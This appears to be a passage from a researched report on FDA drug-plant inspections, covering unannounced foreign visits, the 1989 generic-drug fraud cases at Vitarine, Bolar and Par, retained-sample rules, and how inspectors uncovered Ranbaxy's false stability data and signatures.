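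The firm under inspection also usually supplies the interpreter. Of 18 investigators GAO interviewed, 14 had concerns about this arrangement. One arrived at a Chinese plant that had promised English speakers, found none, and conducted the interviews through a phone app. Another said hired interpreters were sometimes consultants who seemed to be coaching the firm's staff. Seven said language was less of a problem in countries such as India, so the language barrier probably did little to help Ranbaxy. FDA has designed a trial of independent interpreters in China, but in May 2024 it reported the trial was unlikely to start before October.

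### The case for notice

FDA has practical reasons for warning a plant. Sweeney (2025), a deputy director in FDA's inspections office, says in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* that the main one is to make sure the right records and people are available. Sweeney adds that foreign visits involve visas, travel and access to the site. Officials told GAO that notice protects investigators' safety and keeps them from wasting a trip. Without notice, inspectors may also arrive at a plant that makes many drugs in turn when it isn't making the one they came to see. Three of the 18 investigators thought notice could help, for example in a pre-approval inspection, where the firm has a large file to organise.

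Most of the inspectors still disliked advance notice. Fourteen saw drawbacks, chiefly that a firm could fix problems before they arrived, and 12 generally preferred to come unannounced. The argument that firms need time to gather records is not very convincing, because GMP already requires a plant to keep them and to be ready for inspection at any time. An inspector should question any firm that needs twelve weeks to find its batch records. Absent staff are a real problem, but a few days' notice would solve most of it. Three days would let a firm call a laboratory manager back from leave without giving it time to fabricate a year of stability data, although Ranbaxy's overnight forgeries suggest that it could still fake a few documents.

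Visas and safety are harder problems to solve. FDA opened its first foreign offices in 2008, two years after the Paonta Sahib inspection, and investigators who live in India do not have to fly in for each visit. But in June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in India were vacant, as were seven of the nine in China. For safety, FDA decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit in its recent trial, though it has few to spare. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators and lost the same number. If the second investigator would otherwise have inspected another plant, sending two reduces the number of inspections FDA can do.

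### Early unannounced visits and the 2022 trial

FDA began trying unannounced inspections in India in about 2014. *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*, a trade item on GMP, names a Sun Pharmaceuticals plant at Halol and a Dr Reddy's plant at Visakhapatnam among the first, and says that the agency hoped to prevent firms from falsifying documents. The effect is hard to establish. In 2019, FDA officials told GAO that the agency's database still had no field for whether an inspection was unannounced, so anyone comparing the results would first have had to identify the unannounced visits. One investigator said there were no data to judge whether unannounced inspections were better.

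Short notice was still unusual for FDA inspections in India in fiscal year 2018. Investigators from the United States, who generally announced their visits about twelve weeks ahead, took part in 90 percent of inspections there. Investigators from FDA's India office usually gave three to five days' warning and could give as little as 30 minutes, but they took part in only 10 percent.

FDA started a more careful trial in India in March 2022 and extended it to China in July 2023, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). It planned about 250 unannounced inspections, with 72 hours' notice or less and sometimes under an hour, and about 250 announced ones, with at least eight weeks' notice. FDA intended to compare the investigators' observations, the time and money each visit took, and the investigators' views.

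By May 2024 FDA had begun only 114 of these inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. These are too few to show much about serious violations. GAO found that 8 percent of foreign inspections between 2012 and 2018 fell into FDA's worst category, "official action indicated", which means the violations warrant regulatory action. At that rate, the 20 announced visits in India would produce one or two such cases, and even the full 250 would produce only about 20. The unannounced visits also have an extra investigator, so unless announced visits have two people as well, FDA could mistake the effect of the second investigator for the effect of surprise.

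In the first phase, wasted trips were less of a problem than officials had feared. One plant in India had closed, and another, already under an import alert, told the investigators it was not ready. In both cases, FDA sent them to a different plant the next day. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already at work, but this caused no trouble.

### The 2025 policy

Officials had told GAO that the final evaluation of the trial would take several years, and in January 2025 FDA was still evaluating interim results, Pharma Manufacturing reported. On May 6, 2025, before the trial had finished, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants making food, medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice a "double standard". The agency also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators could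 refuse hotels and transport arranged by the firms they inspect, which removes one reason to notify those firms in advance.

FDA defended the change by saying that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. This is good evidence that notice does not hide every problem, but weaker evidence for the new policy, because foreign plants may simply be worse or FDA may choose them differently. GAO's figures for drug plants, which count deficiencies of any kind, show a narrower gap. Between 2012 and 2018, FDA found deficiencies in 64 percent of foreign inspections and 59 percent of domestic ones.

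FDA made 87 percent of its inspections in India without notice in its latest fiscal year, up from 47 percent the year before, according to News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. The figures come from a talk by Elizabeth Miller, who heads FDA's inspections office. The newspaper says the year ended on March 31, but this is probably a mistake. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports increases in both countries in fiscal year 2026.

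Serious findings have not risen along with surprise visits, at least in the first results. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) compares inspections of Indian drug plants in calendar years 2024 and 2025:

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | 158 (56 percent) | 109 (51 percent) |
| Voluntary action indicated (lesser deficiencies) | 106 (37 percent) | 92 (43 percent) |
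| Official action indicated (serious violations) | 20 (7 percent) | 11 (5 percent) |
| Total inspections | 284 | 212 |

The share of plants with serious findings fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if surprise visits were uncovering a great deal of hidden fraud. The share with some deficiency rose from 44 to 49 percent, perhaps because inspectors were seeing more of the ordinary untidiness that firms used to clear away. But the figures do not separate announced from unannounced visits, the policy covered only part of 2025, and a few results were still to come. An analyst quoted by Rediff thought FDA had already weeded out the weaker plants. Firms that can no longer count on a warning may also have started to keep better records, in which case a successful policy would produce fewer serious findings.

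Inspections still take up staff time, and FDA (2026) acknowledged in August that growing travel demands can limit how many it carries out each year. According to RAPS, Sweeney has said that FDA can't make routine visits to plants every two years, though she added that "at some point, we will come." In April 2026 the agency began piloting one-day assessments, and FDA (2026) reported that most of the first 46 or so found nothing that required action. One day leaves little time to compare sets of records, but FDA keeps higher-risk plants out of the pilot and lets investigators stay longer if they find something.

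The new policy also makes it harder to measure what inspectors gain by arriving unannounced. With 87 percent of inspections in India unannounced, few announced ones are left for comparison. If FDA keeps notice mainly for pre-approval inspections, where investigators thought it most useful, the announced and unannounced inspections will differ in more than whether the company was warned.

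## How inspectors found switched samples and false batch records in 1989

When FDA investigators inspected generic drug plants in 1989, they brought copies of at least three of each company's applications, according to Pink Sheet's report of a congressional hearing that September. They compared the applications with the company's tablets and records to check whether the volunteers in the bioequivalence study had taken the company's own product, and whether the factory had made the tested batch as the application described.

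In a full check, investigators first compare tablets left over from the tested batch with the company's current product and with the brand-name drug. They then compare the batch record with documents that other people kept for other reasons, such as ingredient receipts, machine-use logs and staff records.

### What a company gains by testing the brand

A company that secretly gives volunteers the brand both times, and never its own copy, will almost certainly pass. Under FDA's present rule, the laboratory divides the drug level in volunteers' blood after the copy by the level after the brand, and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for that ratio to allow for chance. The copy passes if the whole interval lies between 80 and 125 percent.

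In a two-period crossover study, each volunteer takes both products at different times, so the laboratory can compare each person's two results. The ends of the interval are then

limits = *R* × exp(± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*)),

where *R* is the measured ratio, *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* reflects how much one person's results vary from dose to dose, and *t* is a multiplier from statistical tables. With 24 volunteers and 20 percent within-person variation, *s* is about 0.198 and *t* about 1.72. The interval therefore runs from roughly 9 percent below the measured ratio to 10 percent above it.

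A brand tested against itself should give a ratio near 100 percent and an interval of about 91 to 110 percent, which passes. A copy that delivers 85 percent as much drug gives an interval of about 77 to 94 percent, which fails because the lower end is under 80. Results vary by chance, so on the same assumptions that copy would still pass about one study in four, while the disguised brand would pass about 97 in 100.

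FDA used a different criterion in the 1980s, so a reviewer then would have done a different calculation, but the advantage of testing the brand against itself was much the same.

### Identifying the tablets

Chemists can usually distinguish a generic from the brand by testing the inactive ingredients, but not by testing for the active ingredient, which both contain. In its 1993 rule on retained samples, FDA said that generics and brands generally differ in their binders, fillers and lubricants, and that some products contain their own tracer ingredient. Chemists can detect these differences even after a drug has expired. FDA also planned to photograph tablets and capsules to record their shape, colour and markings.

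If the leftover tablets match the brand-name drug, the company probably tested that drug instead of its own. If they match neither the brand-name drug nor the formula in the batch record, the company may have changed its recipe and falsified the record. If they match the company's own product, the company may have been honest, or somebody may have replaced the leftovers before investigators arrived.

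At American Therapeutics, investigators found study capsules bearing another manufacturer's marks. The company's lawyer told the Pink Sheet that the company had run short of empty capsules and used some made for Squibb, for which it also packaged drugs. This may be true, in which case the marks don't show that the company tested the brand-name drug instead of its own. But even by the lawyer's account the batch record was false, because it stated that the company had used its own capsules. The company never sold the product.

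### Vitarine, Bolar and Par

The three best-known cases involved copies of two blood-pressure drugs, Dyazide and Maxzide, which contain the same two active ingredients. People have sometimes confused which company switched what, partly because two of the companies made a switch during the investigation.

| Company | Brand it copied | What volunteers took as the copy | What FDA collected in 1989 |
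|---|---|---|---|
| Vitarine | Dyazide | Dyazide inside Vitarine's capsules | Samples from Vitarine and two contract laboratories |
| Bolar | Dyazide | Capsules containing the brand's ingredients | Bolar's own product, put there two days earlier |
| Par | Maxzide | Par's own product, made without one ingredient | Tablets from a current production batch |

The first problems found at Vitarine were in its records. Laurence Daurio, the chief investigator there, learned that the company had overstated batch sizes, that its records disagreed with FDA's, and that some batch and inventory records were missing. Vitarine recalled 12 drugs in May 1989. It also told Daurio that it had used the brand-name drug in place of its own product in five bioequivalence studies. Of the products in those studies, only its generic version of Dyazide had reached the market.

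Vitarine's president said the company had uncovered much of the information in its own investigation and handed it over voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. But the company was already facing an FDA inspection. Steven Colton, its former head of research and development, received a 27-month sentence for offences that included substituting six brand-name drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *Bolar Former Exec VP Rivers Faces Possible $1 Mil. Fine*.

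Investigators discovered Bolar's sample switching because of Vitarine's. Both companies had used Pharmakinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore. In 1982, Bolar sent the laboratory four batches of tablets as its copy of the psychiatric drug Mellaril, but the staff suspected that the tablets were Mellaril itself. The laboratory refused to test them and wrote to Bolar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. Bolar then sent tablets that looked like a real generic, Pharmakinetics tested those, and FDA approved the drug. FDA did not discover the letter until its investigation seven years later.

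In late 1986 Pharmakinetics tested Bolar's supposed copy of Dyazide and noticed nothing wrong. On June 23, 1989, its chief scientist, Mark Perkal, heard about Vitarine and examined the Bolar samples that the laboratory had kept. The capsules were closer in colour to brand-name Dyazide than to Bolar's own product. Pink Sheet's *Pharmakinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* summarises court papers that describe what followed.

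Two Bolar officials came to Baltimore on June 27, admitted the substitution and asked Perkal to let them replace the capsules before FDA collected them. He refused several times. They threatened to withdraw their business, leave past bills unpaid and bring the laboratory down with them. Perkal said he would have to consult his rabbi, so the three men flew to New York. The rabbi concluded that Bolar would not give up, and told Perkal to involve himself as little as possible if he allowed the switch. A Bolar official replaced the capsules on June 28, and FDA collected them on June 30.

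Perkal then wrote a false memorandum about the visit, and the memorandum reached FDA, Congress and the grand jury. He later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received four months of home detention, according to Pink Sheet's *Former Pharmakinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*. Jack Rivers, Bolar's former executive vice president, admitted the original substitution and his part in the cover-up. Bolar's product stayed on sale until February 1990 and earned $140 million.

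Par switched samples on July 6, 1989, after FDA investigator Gary Tunkavige asked for tablets left over from the study supporting its generic version of Maxzide. R. K. Patel, one of Par's founders, reportedly substituted tablets from a current production batch, and another Par official saw him do it. According to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*, a senior executive learned of the switch that day, but Par did not tell the FDA until July 21.

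At first nobody outside Par knew why it had switched the samples. Dingell thought that Par had probably tested the brand-name drug in place of its own, as Vitarine had. FDA suggested that Patel was hiding the absence of an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. Prosecutors' 1992 charges support FDA's explanation. They alleged that Par's test batch had passed its study in volunteers without sodium bicarbonate, but that the formula then failed stability testing. According to Pink Sheet, Par's staff added the ingredient and altered the laboratory records so that the test batch appeared to have contained it. Tablets from the real test batch would have exposed the false records because, unlike current tablets, they lacked the ingredient.

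A conviction supports the indictment's accusation. The Federal Register (1994) records that a court sentenced Satish Shah, a research supervisor at Par, for making a false statement to FDA about this drug's formula and testing. Volunteers had therefore taken a product that Par made, but not the one it went on to sell.

In his 2001 oral history, Ritz recalled that Bolar had substituted the brand when FDA wanted a sample. The court papers show instead that Bolar gave the laboratory the brand in 1986, then replaced it with its own product just before FDA came. Ritz also doubted that investigators had proved a substitution anywhere else, but Colton's sentence shows that they had. Both contemporary accounts are more reliable than Ritz's memory more than ten years later.

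### Checking batch records against other documents

Ingredient records can show that a batch record is false. At Par, the record for a muscle relaxant called Orphengesic described a test batch of 50,000 tablets, but raw material records showed that the plant could have made only 25,000. Par told FDA that somebody might have falsified the record to hide a decision to halve the run. According to Pink Sheet, Halsey, another generic maker, withdrew two applications after its own records showed that the ingredients had arrived after the date it gave for making the batch.

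Machine logs allow the same kind of check. If a batch record shows workers pressing tablets on a Tuesday, but the log for that press shows it making another drug all day, at least one of the documents is false. Staff records can expose a signature from someone who was on leave or had not yet joined the company. FDA found a related problem at Alra, where workers had recorded some operations before performing them.

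Many of the clearest contradictions made public in 1989 and 1990 concerned ingredients and batch sizes rather than machines. One likely reason is that suppliers also have records of ingredient deliveries, while a company can rewrite its own machine log along with the batch record.

Some companies made the test batch in a research laboratory and presented it as ordinary production. An FDA investigator reported this at Par's subsidiary Quad, where he also found key records "missing, falsified, or in disarray." Chelsea, another generic maker, often rewrote its test-batch records before filing, so that they described procedures its workers had not used.

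### Two sets of records

A company that departs from its approved formula may keep two records, an accurate one for its own use and a false one for FDA, because its workers still need to know how to make the drug. Ritz recalled that when tablets crumbled in the press, workers ground them up and pressed them again with extra binding or lubricating ingredients. The company would need a record of what worked to make the next batch hold together.

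Bolar kept a second set of records, known as "coversheets", to show inspectors that it had followed the approved formula, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996). Citeline's *Halsey Drug Former President Marcus and Four Other Former Execs Indicted* reports that prosecutors accused Halsey of using alternative formulas, which it hid on "phony cards" and left out of the official batch records. At Superpharm, FDA found several batch records for the same lot number.

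Some of the most useful evidence came from informal notebooks. Tunkavige obtained from Par a school composition book marked "off-the-record". It described unauthorised equipment, reworked products and the recreation of a batch record. One entry was about staff who had tried to evaporate water from a hydrocortisone cream to make it stronger. At Vitarine, a notebook kept by one of Colton's subordinates confirmed that the official batch records were false.

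Tunkavige also found that Par's researchers wrote some results on scrap paper or in unofficial notebooks and added them to the official record later. He told Congress that this would let a company choose which results to report and conceal failed tests from later inspectors. A busy chemist may keep rough notes without intending fraud, but if the company throws them away, inspectors can no longer tell whether it hid any results.

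### When false records agree

Comparing documents reveals false records only if they are inconsistent. Paul Vogel, who ran FDA's compliance work on generic drugs, warned in December 1990 that an audit based only on paperwork might end up "confirming that false records corroborate each other." In a recent case, American Therapeutics had hired an outside consultant to review its applications. FDA checked the first four reviews and found that the consultant had missed false information or discrepancies in all four applications.

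Vogel urged Par to interview the people named in its records as well. Many would not talk, and Dingell said 40 or more employees of Par and Quad had hired criminal lawyers. Investigators had more success when someone agreed to cooperate. Ritz recalled sending one man into his company with a hidden microphone to discuss its double records. In one case, he said, a firm's owner had described changes to a heart drug as "a business decision."

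A forger may also need help from colleagues who have no reason to take the risk. During one inspection, Patel told employees at Par to change an inventory card because it didn't match a batch record, but they refused, according to Dingell's subcommittee.

### Fraud and poor manufacturing

In September 1989 Commissioner Young distinguished fraud from the other problems the sweep had found so far, according to Pink Sheet's *Lilly Inspection Reports for Four Years Requested by Dingell*. Investigators had evidence that two companies had passed off the brand-name drug as their own in bioequivalence studies. Three companies had falsified records of the production runs that supported their applications. The other problems included unapproved manufacturing changes, inadequate records and GMP violations.

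Investigators found more fraud as they went on. By March 1990 FDA had found falsified application data at six or more companies, according to Pink Sheet. In December a memo from Dingell's subcommittee implicated more than a dozen companies and scores of individuals in fraudulent activity. It also reviewed the status of 30 businesses, including three testing laboratories. Their problems varied a good deal:

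| Company | What FDA or the subcommittee reported | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | Rewritten batch records in at least 20 applications | False application data |
| Interpharm | False statements in three applications for clonidine | False application data |
| Biocraft | Six mislabelling recalls since 1988, including a diuretic sold as a malaria drug | GMP |
| Lyphomed | Repeated failures in process checks and laboratory controls | GMP |
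| Alra | Steps recorded before workers performed them | GMP, but capable of hiding fraud |
| Barre-National | Reported successful stability tests for one lotion but left out failures | Treated mainly as poor manufacturing, though the omission was misleading |

A GMP fault can be more dangerous to patients than a falsified record. A malaria patient who takes Biocraft's mislabelled diuretic gets no treatment for the disease, while a drug with a rewritten batch record might work well. Chelsea argued that its products were still safe and effective, but FDA had approved them based on those records and could no longer rely on them as evidence.

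A case can also move between the two categories as investigators learn more. The December memo described the applications of Pharmaceutical Basics in Denver as free of fraud allegations. In 1992 a research manager at the Chicago-based company pleaded guilty to misstating the size of test batches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Generic Drugs Admit Fraud* (1992).

Ritz recalled that FDA found problems at all thirty of the leading generic makers it inspected, though he said he could not claim that there was clear fraud at all of them. His account and the report that two of the first twelve companies were clean could both be true, because those two, Able and Zenith, had little production at the time and may not have been among his thirty.

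He also estimated that the task force had prosecuted about 35 companies and brought roughly 140 prosecutions of individuals, counting some people more than once. The 140 includes cases up to his retirement at the end of 1999, by which time the task force had also prosecuted makers of brand-name drugs. The subcommittee's official count from 1990 can't confirm or refute his figures, because it covers a much shorter period and counts people and companies implicated rather than charged. His figures are best treated as a rough estimate for the whole task force, not as a total for the 1989 sweep.

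Even an exact count would understate the misconduct. Ritz said that cases took two years on average and that investigators often had 600 to 1,000 boxes of documents to read. Prosecutors chose which companies to pursue, and usually dropped a case if they could not bring felony charges.

### Pre-approval inspections and retained samples

The 1989 investigators often arrived after FDA had approved a drug and patients had been taking it for years. Pre-approval inspections let FDA check the evidence before making its decision. By 1993 it gave priority to new active ingredients, copies of the 200 most prescribed drugs, and drugs for which a small change in dose can cause harm. For other drugs, it inspected if the plant was new or had not been inspected recently, or if the application was the company's first. An established company with a less common drug might still get approval without a visit.

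FDA also needed to make sure investigators would find the right tablets. According to Pink Sheet's *Bioequivalence Samples Must Be Retained for at Least Five Years*, it issued an interim rule on retained samples in November 1990, less than two weeks after confirmation that Bolar's study samples had been the brand-name drug. FDA traced the rule to a task force report from February 1988, before most of the scandal became public, though the timing suggests a response to Bolar.

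Under the final rule of 1993, a laboratory hired for the study must keep the samples of both the copy and the brand. Some companies asked to store the samples themselves, but FDA refused, to stop them from replacing or altering the tablets. A laboratory without suitable storage can hire an independent one. A hired laboratory that goes out of business must send the samples to an independent third party, not back to the company.

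The laboratory must also choose which tablets to keep. If a company sends ten bottles, for example, the laboratory picks some at random for the volunteers and keeps the others unopened. A company that selected the samples itself could send the brand-name drug for the study and a bottle of its own product for FDA. When the laboratory chooses at random, any brand-name tablets disguised as the generic should turn up among the retained samples too.

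The laboratory must hold the samples for at least five years after approval, or after the end of the study if FDA does not approve the drug. Companies objected that many drugs would expire by then. FDA answered that its chemists could still identify an expired drug, and that it needed the samples in case it had not inspected before approval or if doubts arose later. It estimated the total cost at about $100,000 a year for some 360 applications, or less than $300 each.

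The rule would probably have made Par's switch harder if an outside laboratory had run the study, since Tunkavige could have collected the tablets there. It is less clear that the rule would have stopped Bolar, because Pharmakinetics already had the samples and Bolar got to them by threatening to take its business elsewhere. FDA now requires separate storage with limited access and a written assurance that the samples came from the study. It asked for views on tamper-evident packaging and a designated custodian but required neither. A company that tests its own drug also keeps the samples, so no outside laboratory holds them.

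Laboratories have not always followed the rule. FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) reports that inspectors frequently find no retained samples at study sites, often because staff have returned them to the company. Sometimes the company or a packaging contractor has already decided which tablets each volunteer will receive, so the laboratory cannot choose at random. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics wrongly believe the rule does not apply to them.

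FDA has since reduced the number of samples it expects laboratories to keep. The original rule could require as many as 300 tablets or capsules, according to RAPS's *FDA Trims Reserve Testing Quantity Requirements*. The 2024 guidance generally accepts 30 single doses each of the copy and the brand, as RAPS's *FDA Reduces Number of Samples to Retain for BA/BE Testing* explains. That should make it easier for a small clinic to comply, but it leaves FDA with fewer tablets for further tests if the first results look suspicious.

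## How inspectors found Ranbaxy's false stability data

In 1989, investigators mostly wanted to know which tablets a company had tested and how it had made them. At Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in February 2006, inspectors also had to find out when the company had tested its tablets and how it had stored them beforehand. Drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so a stability result means little without both facts.

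The most detailed public account is a letter of February 25, 2009, in which FDA (2009) told Ranbaxy's chief executive, Malvinder Singh, that the company had made untrue statements in its drug applications. Much of the letter's evidence came from Ranbaxy itself. Inspectors found badly stored samples, and the company's attempts to explain them over the next two years exposed the false test dates.

### Samples in refrigerators

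During the five-day inspection, FDA's team found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators. Ranbaxy's staff had moved them there from the stability chambers and kept them there until the laboratory tested them. Many belonged to room-temperature or accelerated studies. The logbooks did not show which samples were in the refrigerators, how long they had been there or why.

Eban writes that the unlogged samples were in the stability chambers, but FDA wrote in its letter that they were in refrigerators. Refrigeration is worse, because unlogged samples in a chamber would at least have stayed at the right temperature.

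Each of Ranbaxy's applications included a protocol, or test plan, for keeping samples at a stated humidity, either at controlled room temperature or in the harsher accelerated conditions. None mentioned a refrigerator. A reviewer who saw a 12-month result would have assumed that the tablet was tested soon after it left the chamber. FDA called the protocols and the data false because of this omission, a charge that would hold even if every number in the tables were correct.

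A laboratory can't always test a sample on the day it comes out of the stability chamber, so refrigerating it briefly to keep it from degrading further can be legitimate. But the firm has to record when the sample went into the refrigerator and when it came out, and tell FDA.

### What cold storage does to a result

The Arrhenius equation gives a rough idea of how much the refrigerators could matter. It relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature:

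*k* = *A* exp(−*E*/*RT*),

where *k* is the rate of decay, *A* is a constant for the reaction, *E* is the activation energy (the energy barrier that the molecules must overcome), *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. Dividing the rate at one temperature by the rate at another removes *A*. With an activation energy of 83 kilojoules per mole, a common assumption for drugs, the comparison between a refrigerator at 5 °C and a room at 25 °C is

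*k*(5 °C) / *k*(25 °C) = exp[−(83,000/8.314) × (1/278.15 − 1/298.15)] ≈ 0.09.

The drug decays in the refrigerator at about 9 percent of its room-temperature rate, so 200 days there age it by about 18 days.

The answer depends on the assumed activation energy. At 50 kilojoules per mole the 200 days would count as about 47 days, and at 120 as about six. The temperature is also an assumption, because FDA blacked it out in the public copy of its letter. Florence, Luce and colleagues give 4 °C in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, which would make the 200 days count as about 16. They take that figure from facts Ranbaxy agreed to in 2013, which also cover its Dewas plant, so it may not describe the refrigerators at Paonta Sahib.

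Suppose that a drug loses 1 percent of its active ingredient a month at 25 °C and fails if it falls below 90 percent. A company could report any of these four samples as a 12-month room-temperature result:

| History of the sample | Equivalent age at 25 °C | Active ingredient left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months in the chamber, tested at once | 12 months | 88 percent | Fail |
| 12 months in the chamber, then 200 days in the refrigerator | 12.6 months | 87.4 percent | Fail |
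| 6 months in the chamber, then 6 in the refrigerator | 6.5 months | 93.5 percent | Pass |
| 12 months in the refrigerator | 1.1 months | 98.9 percent | Pass |

In the second case, the cold has preserved the true result almost perfectly, and only the test date is wrong. In the third and fourth, it has turned a failure into a pass. A chemist cannot tell these histories apart by examining the tablet, because working backwards from the amount of decay requires knowing how fast the drug decays at room temperature, which the study is supposed to establish. The logbook was the only record that could have shown which history was true.

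The same arithmetic applies to samples that a laboratory tests together. If staff take samples out of the chamber at three, six and nine months, refrigerate the first two and test all three at nine months, the tablets will have aged by about 3.5, 6.3 and 9 months, so the trend will be nearly right. If staff instead miss the first two dates and take all three samples out at nine months, all three will have aged nine months and the results will show no decline between the third month and the ninth.

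Accelerated studies typically run at 40 °C. On the same assumptions, a drug decays about five times as fast at 40 °C as at 25 °C, so 200 days in a refrigerator would age an accelerated sample by the equivalent of less than four days at 40 °C. The equation also does not account for moisture or physical changes, such as a capsule shell that hardens and releases the drug more slowly. Ranbaxy later acknowledged that its refrigerator met neither the temperature nor the humidity range for a stability chamber, according to Corporate Crime Reporter.

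### Ranbaxy's explanations

Ranbaxy answered the inspectors' observations on March 20, April 20 and May 25, 2006, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology. FDA was not satisfied and sent its warning letter in June. The company replied on August 26 with corrected stability reports for several products, including the antifungal fluconazole and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin.

The corrections showed that Ranbaxy had given FDA false test dates. The laboratory had done some tests several months later than the dates in the applications. Ranbaxy had also reported results for successive intervals, such as three, six, nine and twelve months, when the laboratory had done all the tests on one day or within a few days. After sending these corrections, Ranbaxy continued to give the old dates for fluconazole and ciprofloxacin in its annual reports to FDA. By then the company knew that the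 dates were wrong, though one department may not have told another.

In November 2006 Singh led a delegation to FDA's headquarters to ask the agency to resume approvals. Eban reports that the regulators refused and asked for the audits that an outside consultant, Parexel, had done for the company. Ranbaxy claimed the audits were confidential. In July 2007, five months after federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters, the company's lawyer sent FDA the results of a "verification project" in which Ranbaxy and a hired consultant had compared stability reports with the original records.

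| What Ranbaxy examined | What it reported |
|---|---|
| The refrigerators on February 22, 2006, the third day of the inspection | 239 samples for US drug applications |
| 129 of those samples, which had 171 test reports | Wrong test dates in all 171 reports, 122 wrong result values, 13 wrong estimates of time in the refrigerator and one wrong package type |
| Stability data in 15 approved applications | 1,676 errors in test dates, packaging and results |
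| Stability data in pending applications (FDA blacked out how many) | 2,257 wrong test dates, and errors in 1,385 entries for results and specification limits |

The 171 wrong reports are hard to explain as typing mistakes, because careless staff would still get some dates right. If every report has the wrong date, the most likely explanation is that staff routinely entered the date a test was due instead of the date they did it. Ranbaxy chose these reports because their samples had been in the refrigerators, so they do not represent its work as a whole. But the audit of the 15 approved applications also found an average of about 112 errors per application.

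The 122 wrong results are more ambiguous. FDA described them as values that staff had copied incorrectly from the raw data, so the original readings must have survived. Honest copying errors should make a drug look worse about as often as better. FDA's letter did not give the direction of the errors or the number of entries Ranbaxy had checked, so readers cannot tell whether the mistakes favoured the company or calculate an error rate.

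Ranbaxy also had no documents that clearly showed how long the samples had been refrigerated. In a list dated August 22, 2006, the company estimated that 67 samples for US filings, many of them from exhibit batches, had spent between 2 and 201 days in the refrigerators. If degradation has an activation energy of 83 kilojoules per mole, 201 days in a refrigerator would make little difference to a sample that had already spent the right number of months in its chamber. But FDA could not assume a sample had spent that long in its chamber without a record of when it was taken out.

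### Corrections that disagreed

FDA then compared the corrected reports with one another. Ranbaxy had sent one set for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with the verification report in July 2007, and filed another for the same batches in an annual report that November. It stated in the July set that some room-temperature samples had spent up to 116 days in refrigerators, but did not mention refrigeration in the November set. Some test dates and results also differed.

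Ranbaxy sent one set of stability reports to FDA's manufacturing compliance office and a different set to the agency's generic drugs office. Three Ranbaxy employees had prepared, checked and approved each set. Wherever the two differed, at least one had to be wrong, but the signatures could not show which. A reviewer in either office would have seen a complete and consistent set of reports, so FDA found the problem only when it compared the two.

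A second discrepancy concerned a drug that might have failed stability testing. In June 2007 Ranbaxy corrected the stability data in a pending application for a new drug and assured FDA that none of the changes affected its earlier conclusions about the product's stability. In the same document, it withdrew one type of packaging because of the 18-month data. The corrected figures showed that an impurity in one batch had exceeded its limit. In September the company submitted the old and new figures together, which showed that it had originally reported the impurity as within the limit.

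FDA wrote that Ranbaxy had "erroneously" reported the pass, and did not accuse anyone of inventing it. Ranbaxy also disclosed the correct figure and withdrew the packaging before FDA approved it. But it told FDA that the corrections made no difference, which was untrue, and FDA could discover this only by reading the revised table.

### Signatures from absent employees

On March 3, 2008, investigator Jose Hernandez and chemist Susanna Ford began a five-day inspection of Batamandi, a second unit at Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy had made exhibit batches there in July and August 2006, weeks after FDA's warning letter about the main plant. The inspectors compared the signatures on the records with a log that security guards kept at the gate.

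FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) describes 21 instances in which the two did not match. In 14, supervisors had signed or initialled that they had verified equipment cleaning on days when the guards' log showed they were not at the unit. In four, an employee had initialled manufacturing steps as checked without being there. In the other three, the people who supposedly did the work had come in that day but left before it started. A single instance could cover several days, and one batch record had the same absent employee's initials for six dates.

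The second signature guards against human error. If one worker forgets to clean a mixer properly, traces of the previous drug can contaminate the next one, so GMP requires another person to check the work. A supervisor who signs later, somewhere else, can confirm only that the first worker filled in the form.

Ranbaxy replied that the guards did not keep the handwritten log as an accurate record of who came and went. That is a reasonable objection to a single missing entry, but in the same paragraph Ranbaxy relied on the log to show that one of the employees had been present on every other day he signed. It also conceded that two of the others had been absent. One of them had believed that he "did not have to be physically present" to sign for a check, and had asked a colleague to bring the records to him at the main plant.

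In the three cases where employees had apparently left early, Ranbaxy said it had interviewed them and concluded that they were still there, but it gave FDA no record of the interviews. The log contradicts Ranbaxy's conclusion more directly here than in the other cases, because a guard had written down when the employees left.

The explanation about signing elsewhere may be true, and it makes the employee look more ignorant than dishonest. If so, the practice was open enough for a colleague to carry records between buildings, and the quality staff who later reviewed them noticed nothing wrong. To fix the problem, Ranbaxy rewrote its procedure to require checkers to be present, but the new version let workers write on blank paper if the official form was unavailable and copy the entries later. FDA rejected this, as it had objected to similar scraps of paper at Par in 1989.

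Ranbaxy had registered Batamandi separately from Paonta Sahib, but the inspectors found that the same managers ran production and quality at both, and that Paonta Sahib did some of Batamandi's testing. FDA withdrew the separate registration in May 2008 and treated the two as one plant. Without that change, FDA's 2006 hold on new drugs from Paonta Sahib might not have covered Batamandi.

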